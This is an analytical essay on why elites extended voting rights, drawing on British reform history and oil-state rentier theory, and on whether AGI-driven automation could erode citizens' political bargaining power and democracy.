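Fear was the main reason, as Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In their model, a rich elite governs and a poor majority cannot vote but can revolt. Acemoglu (2024), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, gives a simple version with two main numbers. The elite's share of national income is θ (theta), and the share of the economy that a revolt would destroy is μ (mu). Without a revolt, the poor receive 1 − θ of national income. After one, they share everything that is left, which is 1 − μ. Revolt therefore pays when

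1 − μ > 1 − θ, or more simply, θ > μ

Suppose national income is 100 a year, the elite receives half of it (θ = 0.5), and a revolt would destroy 30% of it (μ = 0.3). The poor receive 50 without a revolt and 70 after one. The elite would lose everything in a revolt, so it has to respond to the threat.

The elite could try paying the poor to stay calm. But revolts are hard to organise, and the poor may manage one only in years of unrest, such as during a slump or after a lost war. Suppose three years in five are like this, and taxes can transfer at most 25 a year to the poor. The elite has no reason to pay in quiet years, so the payments average 15 a year and bring the poor to 65. They would still do better by revolting while they can. A promise to keep paying in quiet years would satisfy them if they believed it, but they have no reason to.

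The vote makes the promise credible because it turns a temporary ability to revolt into a lasting power to set taxes. The poor majority can then take 25 every year. The elite's other option is repression, which in the model costs everyone a share of their income in each year of unrest:

| What the elite does | Average income of the poor | Average income of the elite |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the poor revolt | 70 | 0 |
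| Pays 25 in years of unrest only | 65 if they accept, but revolt pays more | 35 if they accept |
| Extends the vote | 75 | 25 |
| Represses, at a cost of 90% of income | 23 | 23 |
| Represses, at a cost of 10% of income | 47 | 47 |

With these numbers, the elite extends the vote if repression is very expensive and represses if it is cheap. The table treats each policy as permanent. In the full model, the poor sometimes wait because they expect to get the vote next time, so the elite may delay reform and occasionally face a revolt.

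More frequent unrest can make democracy less likely. If the poor could revolt in nine years out of ten, the payments would average 22.5 and bring them to 72.5, so they would accept the payments. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state long before full democracy. This argument also makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory can then explain both why a country with a strong workers' movement did not extend the vote and why one with a weak movement did.

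Democracy also requires a moderate level of inequality. In a very equal society, the poor gain little from revolt, so the elite has little reason to give them the vote. In a very unequal one, the poor would use the vote to take so much that the elite would rather repress them than let them vote.

### The reform of 1832

Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first major electoral reform, opposed universal suffrage. "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow," he told Parliament. The year before, farm labourers across the English countryside had begun burning property and breaking threshing machines in the Swing riots.

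Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 of these riots. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved Grey's bill by 302 votes to 301, and he then called an election that was in effect a referendum on it. Reformers gained more seats in constituencies with more riots within 10 kilometres. The paper's basic estimate is that the riots account for about half of the reformers' gains since the 1830 election.

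Local hardship could have caused both the riots and the votes. The riots began in Sevenoaks in Kent and spread along the roads, so the study used travel time from Sevenoaks as an instrument. The estimated effect was then larger. The riots also did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. These results are good evidence that violence helped the reformers win.

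However, the labourers who rioted did not get the vote. The 1832 law gave it to town householders with property worth at least £10 a year in rent and to county tenants who paid £50. The electorate grew from 2–3% of England's population to 4–6%. In 1847 at most one in six men in the United Kingdom was registered to vote, and in the Irish county of Mayo only one in 50, according to *How many people could vote in the UK* (Spychal, 2026).

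Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model cannot explain such a limited reform. As they acknowledge, a reform that leaves the poor a minority of voters does not commit the elite to anything. Grey's government may instead have wanted to stop the middle class from allying with the poor. Middle-class organisations supported the protests of May 1832, when the House of Lords was blocking the bill. The king then promised to appoint new lords if necessary, and the bill passed.

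*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (Cox, Fresh and Saiegh, 2023) argues that reform made repression easier. Landowners had long opposed professional police because they feared the king would control them. The reforms of the 1830s gave property owners more control over elections and public budgets, so they became willing to pay for police. From 1835 towns had to set up police forces, and those near the Swing riots spent about 35% more per person on them than other towns did, though the difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level. If this account is right, some people got the vote because the state needed their money, and the state spent part of that money on controlling people who still couldn't vote.

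### Party rivalry and schools

The reform of 1867 gave the vote to many urban workers and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Competition between parties plausibly explains the reform. The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli helped defeat a Liberal bill in 1866, then passed a more radical one himself, perhaps hoping the new voters would support his party out of gratitude.

Acemoglu and Robinson doubt this, partly because the Conservatives lost the next election. The law also increased the number of voters by 145% in the towns but only 45% in the counties, where Conservatives were strongest. They think an economic slump and riots in London's Hyde Park had convinced both parties that reform was coming, so each tried to shape it to its own advantage. The two explanations are compatible, since unrest can force politicians to pass a reform while party rivalry determines what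 it contains.

Some of the elite may also have gained from a larger electorate. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, trace reform to divisions within the elite rather than a threat from below. A politician can win over a few hundred voters with jobs and favours, but doing so becomes expensive with many thousands, so extending the vote can reduce this wasteful spending.

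Another theory is that industrial employers needed educated workers and accepted democracy in return. Parliament committed to universal schooling in 1870, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% that year to 100% in 1900. But new voters may have been the ones who demanded schools. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of why democracies arise and survive, adds that the benefits of schooling took decades to arrive and spread across the economy, so a single factory owner had little reason to support it. And Prussia made schooling compulsory in the 18th century, long before it was a democracy.

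### Soldiers and women

The First World War led to Britain's largest extension of the vote. The electorate grew from 7.7 million (28% of adults) in 1910 to 21.4 million (78%) in 1919, according to UK Parliament's *The vote for some*. The old rules required a year's residence in the country before an election, which would have prevented many soldiers from voting. According to UK Parliament, Conservatives demanded a "soldier's vote", and Liberal and Labour politicians wanted to include workers who supported the war effort. The 1918 law connected voting with military service by letting servicemen vote at 19, two years earlier than other men, and by taking the vote from conscientious objectors for five years.

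Von Knebel also finds that most European countries that introduced universal suffrage did so around major wars. A government that needs millions of soldiers has a reason to offer them something in return. But Britain's army relied on volunteers until 1916, so conscription cannot explain the country's voting reforms of 1867 and 1884. Wars also cause unrest, so it is hard to tell whether governments extended the vote because they needed soldiers or because they feared revolt. Sweden stayed neutral in the First World War and still extended the vote after workers' protests in 1918. The Soviet Union had an enormous conscript army but no free elections.

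Women's suffrage fits the theories of need and fear less well. In January 1917 a cross-party conference rejected equal terms for women by 12 votes to 10, then approved a limited vote for women by 9 to 8, according to UK Parliament. The 1918 act gave the vote to about 8.4 million women aged 30 or over who met a property qualification or whose husbands did. UK Parliament's *The Representation of the People Act 1918* quotes the conference's chairman, who later explained that it had chosen the age of 30 to keep the numbers of male and female voters roughly equal. The age limit excluded many of the young women who had worked in munitions factories, so the vote was at most a partial reward for war work. Women gained equal voting rights in 1928.

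British campaigners had been demanding votes for women for more than half a century. Some suffragettes bombed railway stations, but they never threatened to overthrow the state. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute women's suffrage mostly to changing social values. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime, after a petition with almost 32,000 signatures. A group can win political rights without an army or a credible threat of revolution, although these women could appeal to male relatives and allies who already had the vote.

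### How AI changes the calculation

AI could affect every number in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. If income moves from workers to the owners of AI, θ rises, which by itself makes revolt more attractive. But AI could also make revolt less attractive by raising μ, for example if owners could shut down the machines that rebels want to seize.

Suppose total income is 100, and the elite's share of it (θ) rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the share a revolt would destroy (μ) rises from 0.3 to 0.9. Before the change, the poor could increase their income from 50 to 70 by revolting. Afterwards they receive only 20, but a revolt would reduce that to 10. Although inequality has grown, the poor no longer have a credible threat of revolt, so the elite no longer needs to offer them payments or the vote.

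In the model, every revolt succeeds. A real revolt against armed robots would probably fail, and a low chance of success has much the same effect as a higher μ. If rebels have a one in ten chance of taking over an undamaged economy and otherwise get nothing, their expected income is also 10.

AI would not necessarily increase the losses from a revolt, though. Doctors and engineers can flee a revolution and take their skills with them, but data centres would remain. If rebels could capture an automated economy intact, they might lose less than earlier revolutionaries did. They could also use cheap autonomous drones. The rise in μ to 0.9 therefore depends on an assumption about who controls the machines and the weapons.

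Even if people could still gain from revolting, AI could make repression easy enough to prevent them from doing so. Face recognition already seems to reduce protest in China. Higher inequality also gives the elite more reason to resist democracy, because it would lose more if the poor set taxes. A dictatorship with AGI could therefore have little reason to become a democracy.

### Is democracy a passing phase?

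Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, extends this reasoning to countries that are already democratic. Nearly all states were dictatorships for most of the five thousand years since the first ones appeared. Democracy has been common for only about two centuries, and ancient Greece's democracies disappeared after a similar period. History alone therefore gives little reason to expect democracy to remain common.

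Garfinkel draws on Acemoglu and Robinson to explain why democracy spread when it did. Voters in farming societies could demand that the government divide up large estates. Factories are harder to divide, and their owners can threaten to build elsewhere, so industrial elites had less to fear from voters. Refusing reform was also riskier for them, because workers lived close together in cities, served in mass armies and could disrupt complex supply chains.

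Full automation would undo much of this. Strikes and refusals to serve would lose their force. Most people might live on welfare payments, and with wealth no longer connected to work, they could demand far more redistribution. Garfinkel estimated roughly an 80% chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies than today.

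That number is hard to justify because it depends on whether democracy is more like the many social changes that proved temporary or like writing and the state, which have lasted for thousands of years. The economic part of the argument is stronger because it identifies what would have to change.

Von Knebel reaches a similar conclusion but doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. This is weak evidence, since strikes and unarmed crowds can also bring down governments. Von Knebel thinks the state's need for soldiers and educated workers mattered more, and AI could reduce that need too.

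The review also suggests that democracies have outperformed their rivals because they have tended to win wars and to handle information better than centralised states such as the Soviet Union, whose planners could not process enough information to run an economy. AI could process that information for a dictator, and automated weapons could make soldiers' loyalty less important. Von Knebel acknowledges that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data.

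### Would established democracies survive?

An institution can survive for reasons other than those that led to its creation. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, but neither took the vote away from people it no longer needed as soldiers. Britain's Parliament likewise kept the 1832 reform after that year's unrest had passed, and eventually extended the vote further.

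Voting rights also give people and parties reasons to defend them. A party that disenfranchises its own supporters loses their votes, and people who gain a representative start taking their demands to that representative. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* that petitioning increased in places that gained representation in 1832, partly because citizens there became better organised.

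But governments have also taken the vote away. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, then disenfranchised 2.8 million men in 1850. In the American South, Black men gained the vote after the Civil War and lost it once the federal government stopped protecting it. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. The state's landowners still depended on Black workers, but this did not protect the workers' rights. In both cases, the right to vote was fairly new, and powerful groups had never accepted it.

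Wealth seems to protect democracies too. The political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. The pattern has weakened since. By 2020 the research institute V-Dem no longer classed Hungary as a democracy, although Hungary was considerably richer than Argentina had been in 1975. Von Knebel cites research finding that economic development makes democratic decline less likely to begin but does not stop decline that has already begun. Only about a fifth of democracies avoided a breakdown once decline began.

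It is unclear whether wealth would still help democracy survive after AGI. In the rich democracies of the past, most people earned a living from work that others needed, and many had savings, education and organisations of their own. An automated economy could have a far higher average income and still leave most people with none of these except what the government gave them. In a later paper, *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), Acemoglu and Robinson also conclude that very unequal societies are less likely to keep democracy, because redistribution gives the rich a motive for a coup.

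The elite might not need a coup, because citizens could keep the right to vote in regular elections that no longer decide much. Similarly, Britain's monarch still has to approve every law, but none has refused since 1708. Acemoglu describes a model in which elites respond to democracy by spending more on lobbying, bribery or private force. Under its basic assumptions, they spend just enough to cancel out the citizens' votes, and policy favours the elites as often as it would in a dictatorship. The vote regains its influence if democracy limits how elites use money and force. In a country that already has free elections, those limits may matter more than whether citizens could still win a revolt.

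## Oil states and governments that do not depend on taxing citizens

Oil states are the closest existing example of governments that can manage without their citizens' money. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Libya and several of their neighbours have at times earned more than half of their revenue from oil. Extracting oil takes few workers and most of the buyers are abroad, so a government can become rich while most of its people contribute little to its income.

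### How oil income weakens citizens' bargaining power

The theory of the rentier state began with a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He noted that governments with oil income could expand without taxing anyone, which left them freer to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, later writers condensed this argument into the slogan "no representation without taxation".

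*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes several ways oil wealth could weaken democracy. People who pay little tax may care less about how the government spends its money. The government can buy support with public jobs and subsidies, and if it pays for nearly everything, it can keep independent unions and business groups from forming. Oil revenue can also pay for soldiers and police. Finally, growth based on oil may not create the educated, specialised workforce that has bargaining power elsewhere. AI could also reduce specialists' bargaining power by doing their work, even in a country whose government earned nothing from AI.

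### Are oil states less likely to become democracies?

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 (most authoritarian) to 10 (most democratic) and estimated:

democracy score = 0.25 × (score five years earlier) − 0.035 × (oil exports as a percentage of GDP) + 0.92 × (logarithm of income per person) + other factors

In the mid-1990s, Kuwait, Nigeria and Angola exported oil worth about 45% of GDP, a level that lowers a country's predicted democracy score by about 1.5 points. The effect is larger in poor countries. A country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points if its income per person were $800, and 0.16 points if it were $8,000. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. Crops employ many more people and bring less money directly to the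 state.

Taxation seems to explain only part of oil's effect on democracy. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, but accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 17%.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data from 1800 to 2006 and, by contrast, found no general tendency for oil to harm democracy. They compared each country with itself over time, a method called country fixed effects, because countries such as Kuwait and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and comparing them can mislead. Ross's result had also lost its statistical significance when he used fixed effects, as he reported in a footnote.

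Comparing a country with itself over time can also miss oil's effect. If oil keeps a dictator in power who would otherwise have fallen, the country's democracy score doesn't change, so oil appears to make no difference. Haber and Menaldo also reviewed 53 resource-dependent states and judged that 45 had been unaffected by their resources or had benefited, because most became more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, object that countries without oil democratized even more.

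Andersen and Ross also think the long data series hides a change in the 1970s. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so the data include hardly any oil states for most of the two centuries. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit. Then governments across the developing world nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms.

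In a reanalysis of Haber and Menaldo's data, countries above and below $100 of oil per person became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, countries below that threshold did so at more than twice the rate of those above it. With a threshold of $500, the difference was fivefold. The effect after 1980 also appears in models with fixed effects. Lall reached the same conclusion after estimating the values missing from Haber and Menaldo's data.

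*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015), a review of the field, suggests another reason studies disagree. A short rise in oil income has no consistent effect on democracy, while high income that lasts for years tends to keep autocrats in power. Autocrats may need those years to build up savings and a system for distributing money to supporters. The review also cites a statistical summary of 29 studies, which found that oil has a negative effect on democracy overall.

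Smith and Waldner think oil hinders democracy mainly in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. A larger neighbour might have absorbed small states such as Qatar if oil had not made them worth protecting. If so, counting each one as a separate dictatorship would exaggerate oil's effect on politics. Elsewhere, Mexico and Indonesia became democracies while producing a lot of oil.

Oil has probably helped some autocracies survive since the 1970s, but there is much less evidence that it destroys democracies. Ross's review found that studies of existing democracies disagree about whether oil makes them more stable, less stable or neither. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) found that Guyana's recent discovery of a great deal of oil had not fundamentally changed its politics in the way the theory predicts.

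### Does being taxed make people demand more?

Experiments can test the link between taxes and political demands more directly than comparisons between countries. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) reports the largest, from Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government began its first citywide property tax campaign there in 2016, and Weigel worked with officials who chose at random which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods collectors would visit. The collectors went door to door, registered owners, wrote a tax number on each house and asked for payment on the spot. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were supposed to pay at the tax ministry, and almost nobody did.

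The campaign raised the share who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. It also made residents about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visits, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

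Residents who paid took part no more than those who didn't. Participation was linked to being registered, which suggests that many people were bargaining. When the state asks people for money, they can refuse until it offers something in return. One resident complained about erosion that the government had ignored and asked, "so why should we pay?" People may also have taken part because the campaign convinced them that the government could do something. The experiment shows that citizens made more demands, but not that the government met them.

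In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) compared the effects of taxes and windfalls on 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district that depends on natural resources and transfers from the central government. One group paid a simulated tax and heard how much of the district's budget came from taxes, while the other paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls. The taxed group was more willing to monitor the government and less supportive of the incumbent, but there was little sign that its members were more willing to take political action. Other researchers reran the analysis and reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked, according to the paper's entry in FORRT's database of replications.

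*Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (Martin, 2016) describes a game played in Uganda in which a leader divided a fund between himself and a citizen. The citizen could give up some of her own money to punish him if her share was too small. Taxed citizens demanded a minimum share about 12% higher than untaxed ones, and the difference was 30% among wage-earning men, who had the most experience with real taxes.

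Martin's explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing money more than one enjoys gaining the same amount. To test it, she also let an untaxed observer punish the leader. If people thought that leaders should treat tax money more fairly, the observer should have punished more when the citizen had paid tax. If the cause was the citizen's own loss, the tax should have made no difference to the observer, as Innovations for Poverty Action's *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda* explains. The results favoured loss aversion. The whole study had 371 participants from Kampala, who played for small sums and could not lose a job or be arrested for punishing a leader.

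The type of tax also matters. In further Ugandan experiments, reported in *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues found that people felt less ownership of public money and were less willing to punish leaders when taxes were hidden in prices. The consumption taxes that Korinek and Lockwood recommend as wages decline could therefore replace the revenue from income tax but not the political pressure that comes with it. Printing the tax separately on every receipt would probably help a little.

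### Norway, Alaska and Kuwait

Oil made Norway, Alaska and Kuwait rich, and each has a large public investment fund. They differ in what citizens can do if the government misuses it:

| | Norway | Alaska | Kuwait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy before oil | Universal suffrage from 1913, large oil find in 1969 | US state from 1959, largest oil find in 1968 | Ruling family in power before exports began in 1946, elected parliament from 1963 |
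| Who controls the fund | Parliament sets the rules, and the central bank invests the money | A public corporation invests, and the legislature decides on spending | A state authority under a government chosen by the emir |
| What citizens receive | Public services, but no individual payment | A yearly cheque, and no state income tax | Free schools and health care, subsidies, public jobs, and no income tax |
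| How they can defend it | National elections | State elections, courts and a vote on changes to the constitution | Very little while parliament is suspended |

Norway's oil fund is worth around $2 trillion, more than $300,000 per resident. The government normally aims to spend no more than about 3% of it a year, which pays for between a fifth and a quarter of the budget. Norwegians have kept paying high taxes, including a 25% VAT on most purchases. The government also taxes oil companies' profits at 78%. Norway already had strong political parties, unions and courts when it found oil.

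Alaska's voters set up their Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and paid the fund's first dividend, $1,000 a person, in 1982. Alaskans have strongly defended the dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% opposed using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government. But when oil revenue fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend by half, and the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature had to approve each year's payment. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and the winner had promised larger dividends. The 2025 dividend was nevertheless $1,000, the same as in 1982 and worth far less after inflation.

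Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's oil fund but not the cheques it pays residents, which now compete with schools and other services for the fund's earnings. Alaska is a weak test of whether democracy can survive without taxes, because its residents still pay federal income tax and federal courts protect their voting rights.

Kuwait fits the rentier theory best, though not perfectly. Before oil exports began, its rulers depended on merchants for money. In 1938 the merchants forced the ruler to accept an elected council, which he dissolved within months. Ross cites the political scientist Jill Crystal's finding that oil then made the government less accountable to the merchants. But Kuwaitis kept making political demands after the state stopped needing their money. After independence they had the most assertive parliament in the Gulf, which questioned ministers and sometimes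 drove them from office.

The emir could still suspend that parliament, as he did in May 2024 for up to four years. His government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship and, with it, their right to many benefits. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, an earlier emir gave every Kuwaiti citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,500 at the time, but they had no legal claim to a second payment.

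### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the experience of oil states to AGI. Laine had already argued, in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, that AI which replaces workers weakens society's incentives to care about people. Drago then named the problem after the resource curse. Their argument has four main steps:

1. AGI does nearly all work more cheaply than people can.
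2. States and companies therefore earn their income mostly from AI and no longer from people's work or taxes.
3. They pay for education, wages and welfare because productive people bring them a return.
4. Once that return disappears, they stop paying, and people can no longer support themselves.

The first step assumes capable robots as well as AGI, but otherwise fits economists' models of full automation. The second step is less certain for governments than for companies, because a government earns nothing from the AI unless it taxes or owns it.

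The third step is the weakest. Rich democracies spend large sums on pensions and care for people who will never work again. These people bring the state little financial return, but they vote, and younger voters support the spending because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Kuwait provides its citizens with education and hospital care without needing their taxes. Rentier theory predicts such spending, because it buys political support. Other oil states do fit Drago and Laine's fears. Oil made Equatorial Guinea one of the richest countries in Africa per person, while most of its people remained poor.

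Whether the fourth step follows depends on what rulers would still want from their people. The Kuwaiti emir's gift in 2011 makes sense if he worried about unrest. A government with AI surveillance and armed robots might have less reason to fear unrest and could keep the money.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to prove that good institutions prevent a resource curse. The reader also doubts that AI would stop improving once it can do every job but is still safely under the control of a few owners. If it kept improving, the owners might lose power too. This possibility makes Drago and Laine's scenario less likely, but it is hardly more reassuring.

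### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, makes a broader argument, starting from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. A company that ignores its staff loses them, and a government that ruins its economy loses tax revenue.

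Their next premise is that AI can replace people in all these systems at about the same time. Competition pushes each company or country to adopt it, since those that keep people in charge may be slower and more expensive. The systems then need people less. People's deliberate control weakens too, because decisions become too fast and complicated for voters to follow, and those with economic power can use it to influence laws and public opinion. Losses in one area make it harder to resist in the others. People might eventually be unable to regain control, even if nobody planned to take it and no single AI made a sudden leap in ability.

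The oil evidence bears on only one part of this argument, the state's need for revenue. It gives moderate support to the claim that governments with other income can ignore their people for longer, but not to the claim that citizens would lose their influence permanently. Ross cites a study of Jordan, which relied partly on foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad. When both fell in the 1980s, pressure for political representation grew. But Jordan's government needed its people again once that income fell, and a government with AGI might never be in that position.

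*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give voters time to react, and they may react even without one, as they did in the 2026 local votes on data centres. The argument needs to explain why people who can see their influence shrinking would fail to stop it. The best explanation is probably competition between countries. Each government might prefer to slow down but fear that its rivals would not.

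The probability of any of this is hard to estimate. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a similar outcome as a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but extremely harmful. In that outcome, AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

### How AI income differs from oil income

The comparison with oil works best for a government that owns or heavily taxes a few very profitable data centres. Like oil fields, they would employ few people, and their revenue could pay for an army. Kuwait shows how an economy can run on workers without political power. Foreigners do most of its private-sector work, but they can't vote, and they lose their right to stay if they lose their jobs. AI systems would be even less able to bargain.

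Unlike oil deposits, AI income can move to another country. A company can serve the same customers from a data centre abroad and record its profits wherever tax is lowest. Most countries have no leading AI company, so their governments are more likely to become poor than to become independent of their citizens.

AI income now goes to companies first, as oil income did before the 1970s. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to protect autocrats only when governments took the profits from foreign firms, so heavy taxation or public ownership of AI could be the step that creates a rentier state. If the companies keep the money, however, the government would depend on a few owners who could threaten to move or to fund its opponents. Ross's review cites a finding that may be relevant, which is that non-tax government income was associated with higher social spending in autocracies but lower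 taxes on elites in democracies.

The most hopeful difference is that many of the countries likely to earn large sums from AI already have elections. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so its voters could decide what to do with the money before anyone had used it to hold on to power. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries over 80 years and found signs of a political resource curse only when they did not account for the democratic institutions that countries had beforehand.

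Even in democracies, windfalls can help elected officials stay in office longer. Ross's review describes seven studies that found this in local politics, in countries including Brazil, India and the United States. In Brazil, extra money from the central government also led to more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor.

In one respect, the danger from AGI is probably greater than the experience of oil states suggests. Even the richest oil states need people as police officers, soldiers and administrators, and oil does not make citizens' own work worthless. A Kuwaiti who loses her public job can still try to start a business. AGI with robots could replace taxpayers, police officers and entrepreneurs at once, which has never happened in an oil state.

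### Would a citizen dividend restore leverage?

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a scenario in which people gradually lose control because they can no longer earn enough to survive. Paying every citizen a dividend from AI profits could solve the most urgent problem by letting them survive, and people who aren't struggling to pay for food have more time for politics.

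A dividend could also give citizens a reason to watch the government. In experiments in Uganda and Ghana, de la Cuesta and colleagues found that people who felt public money belonged to them demanded more from their leaders. Alaskans' defence of their annual cheque from the state's oil fund fits this finding. They care how the fund is managed partly because they see the result in their bank accounts every year. But they have often defended the cheque at the expense of public services, so a dividend doesn't necessarily make voters protect the wider public interest.

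The payment also gives the government something to take away. A worker who dislikes the government can usually keep her job, and she can strike. A person who lives entirely on a state dividend has nothing comparable to withhold, and she may hesitate to join a protest if officials can stop her payment. A ruler can also end many benefits with one decision by withdrawing citizenship, as Kuwait has done. A larger dividend would not remove this danger and might increase it.

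One proposal from the debate about oil is to give the income to citizens and then tax part of it back. If an AI fund could afford $7,000 per person each year, the government could pay that amount, or it could pay $10,000 and collect $3,000 in tax. Citizens would keep the same amount either way, but Martin's experiments suggest that they would watch the $3,000 more carefully if it were collected as tax. The Kananga experiment suggests a limit, because residents there could bargain by refusing to pay. If the government deducts the tax before sending the money, citizens may feel the loss but have nothing to withhold.

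Who legally owns the fund therefore matters more than its size. A constitution could give each citizen a share that officials can't cancel, with courts to enforce the right and independent managers to make the payments. The government would then need parliament's approval to tax that income, as it does to tax wages today. This would give citizens much of the bargaining power taxpayers have now, provided that elections and courts still worked. If they stopped working, a government with loyal police could rewrite the constitution and keep the fund more easily than a government today could replace a striking workforce.
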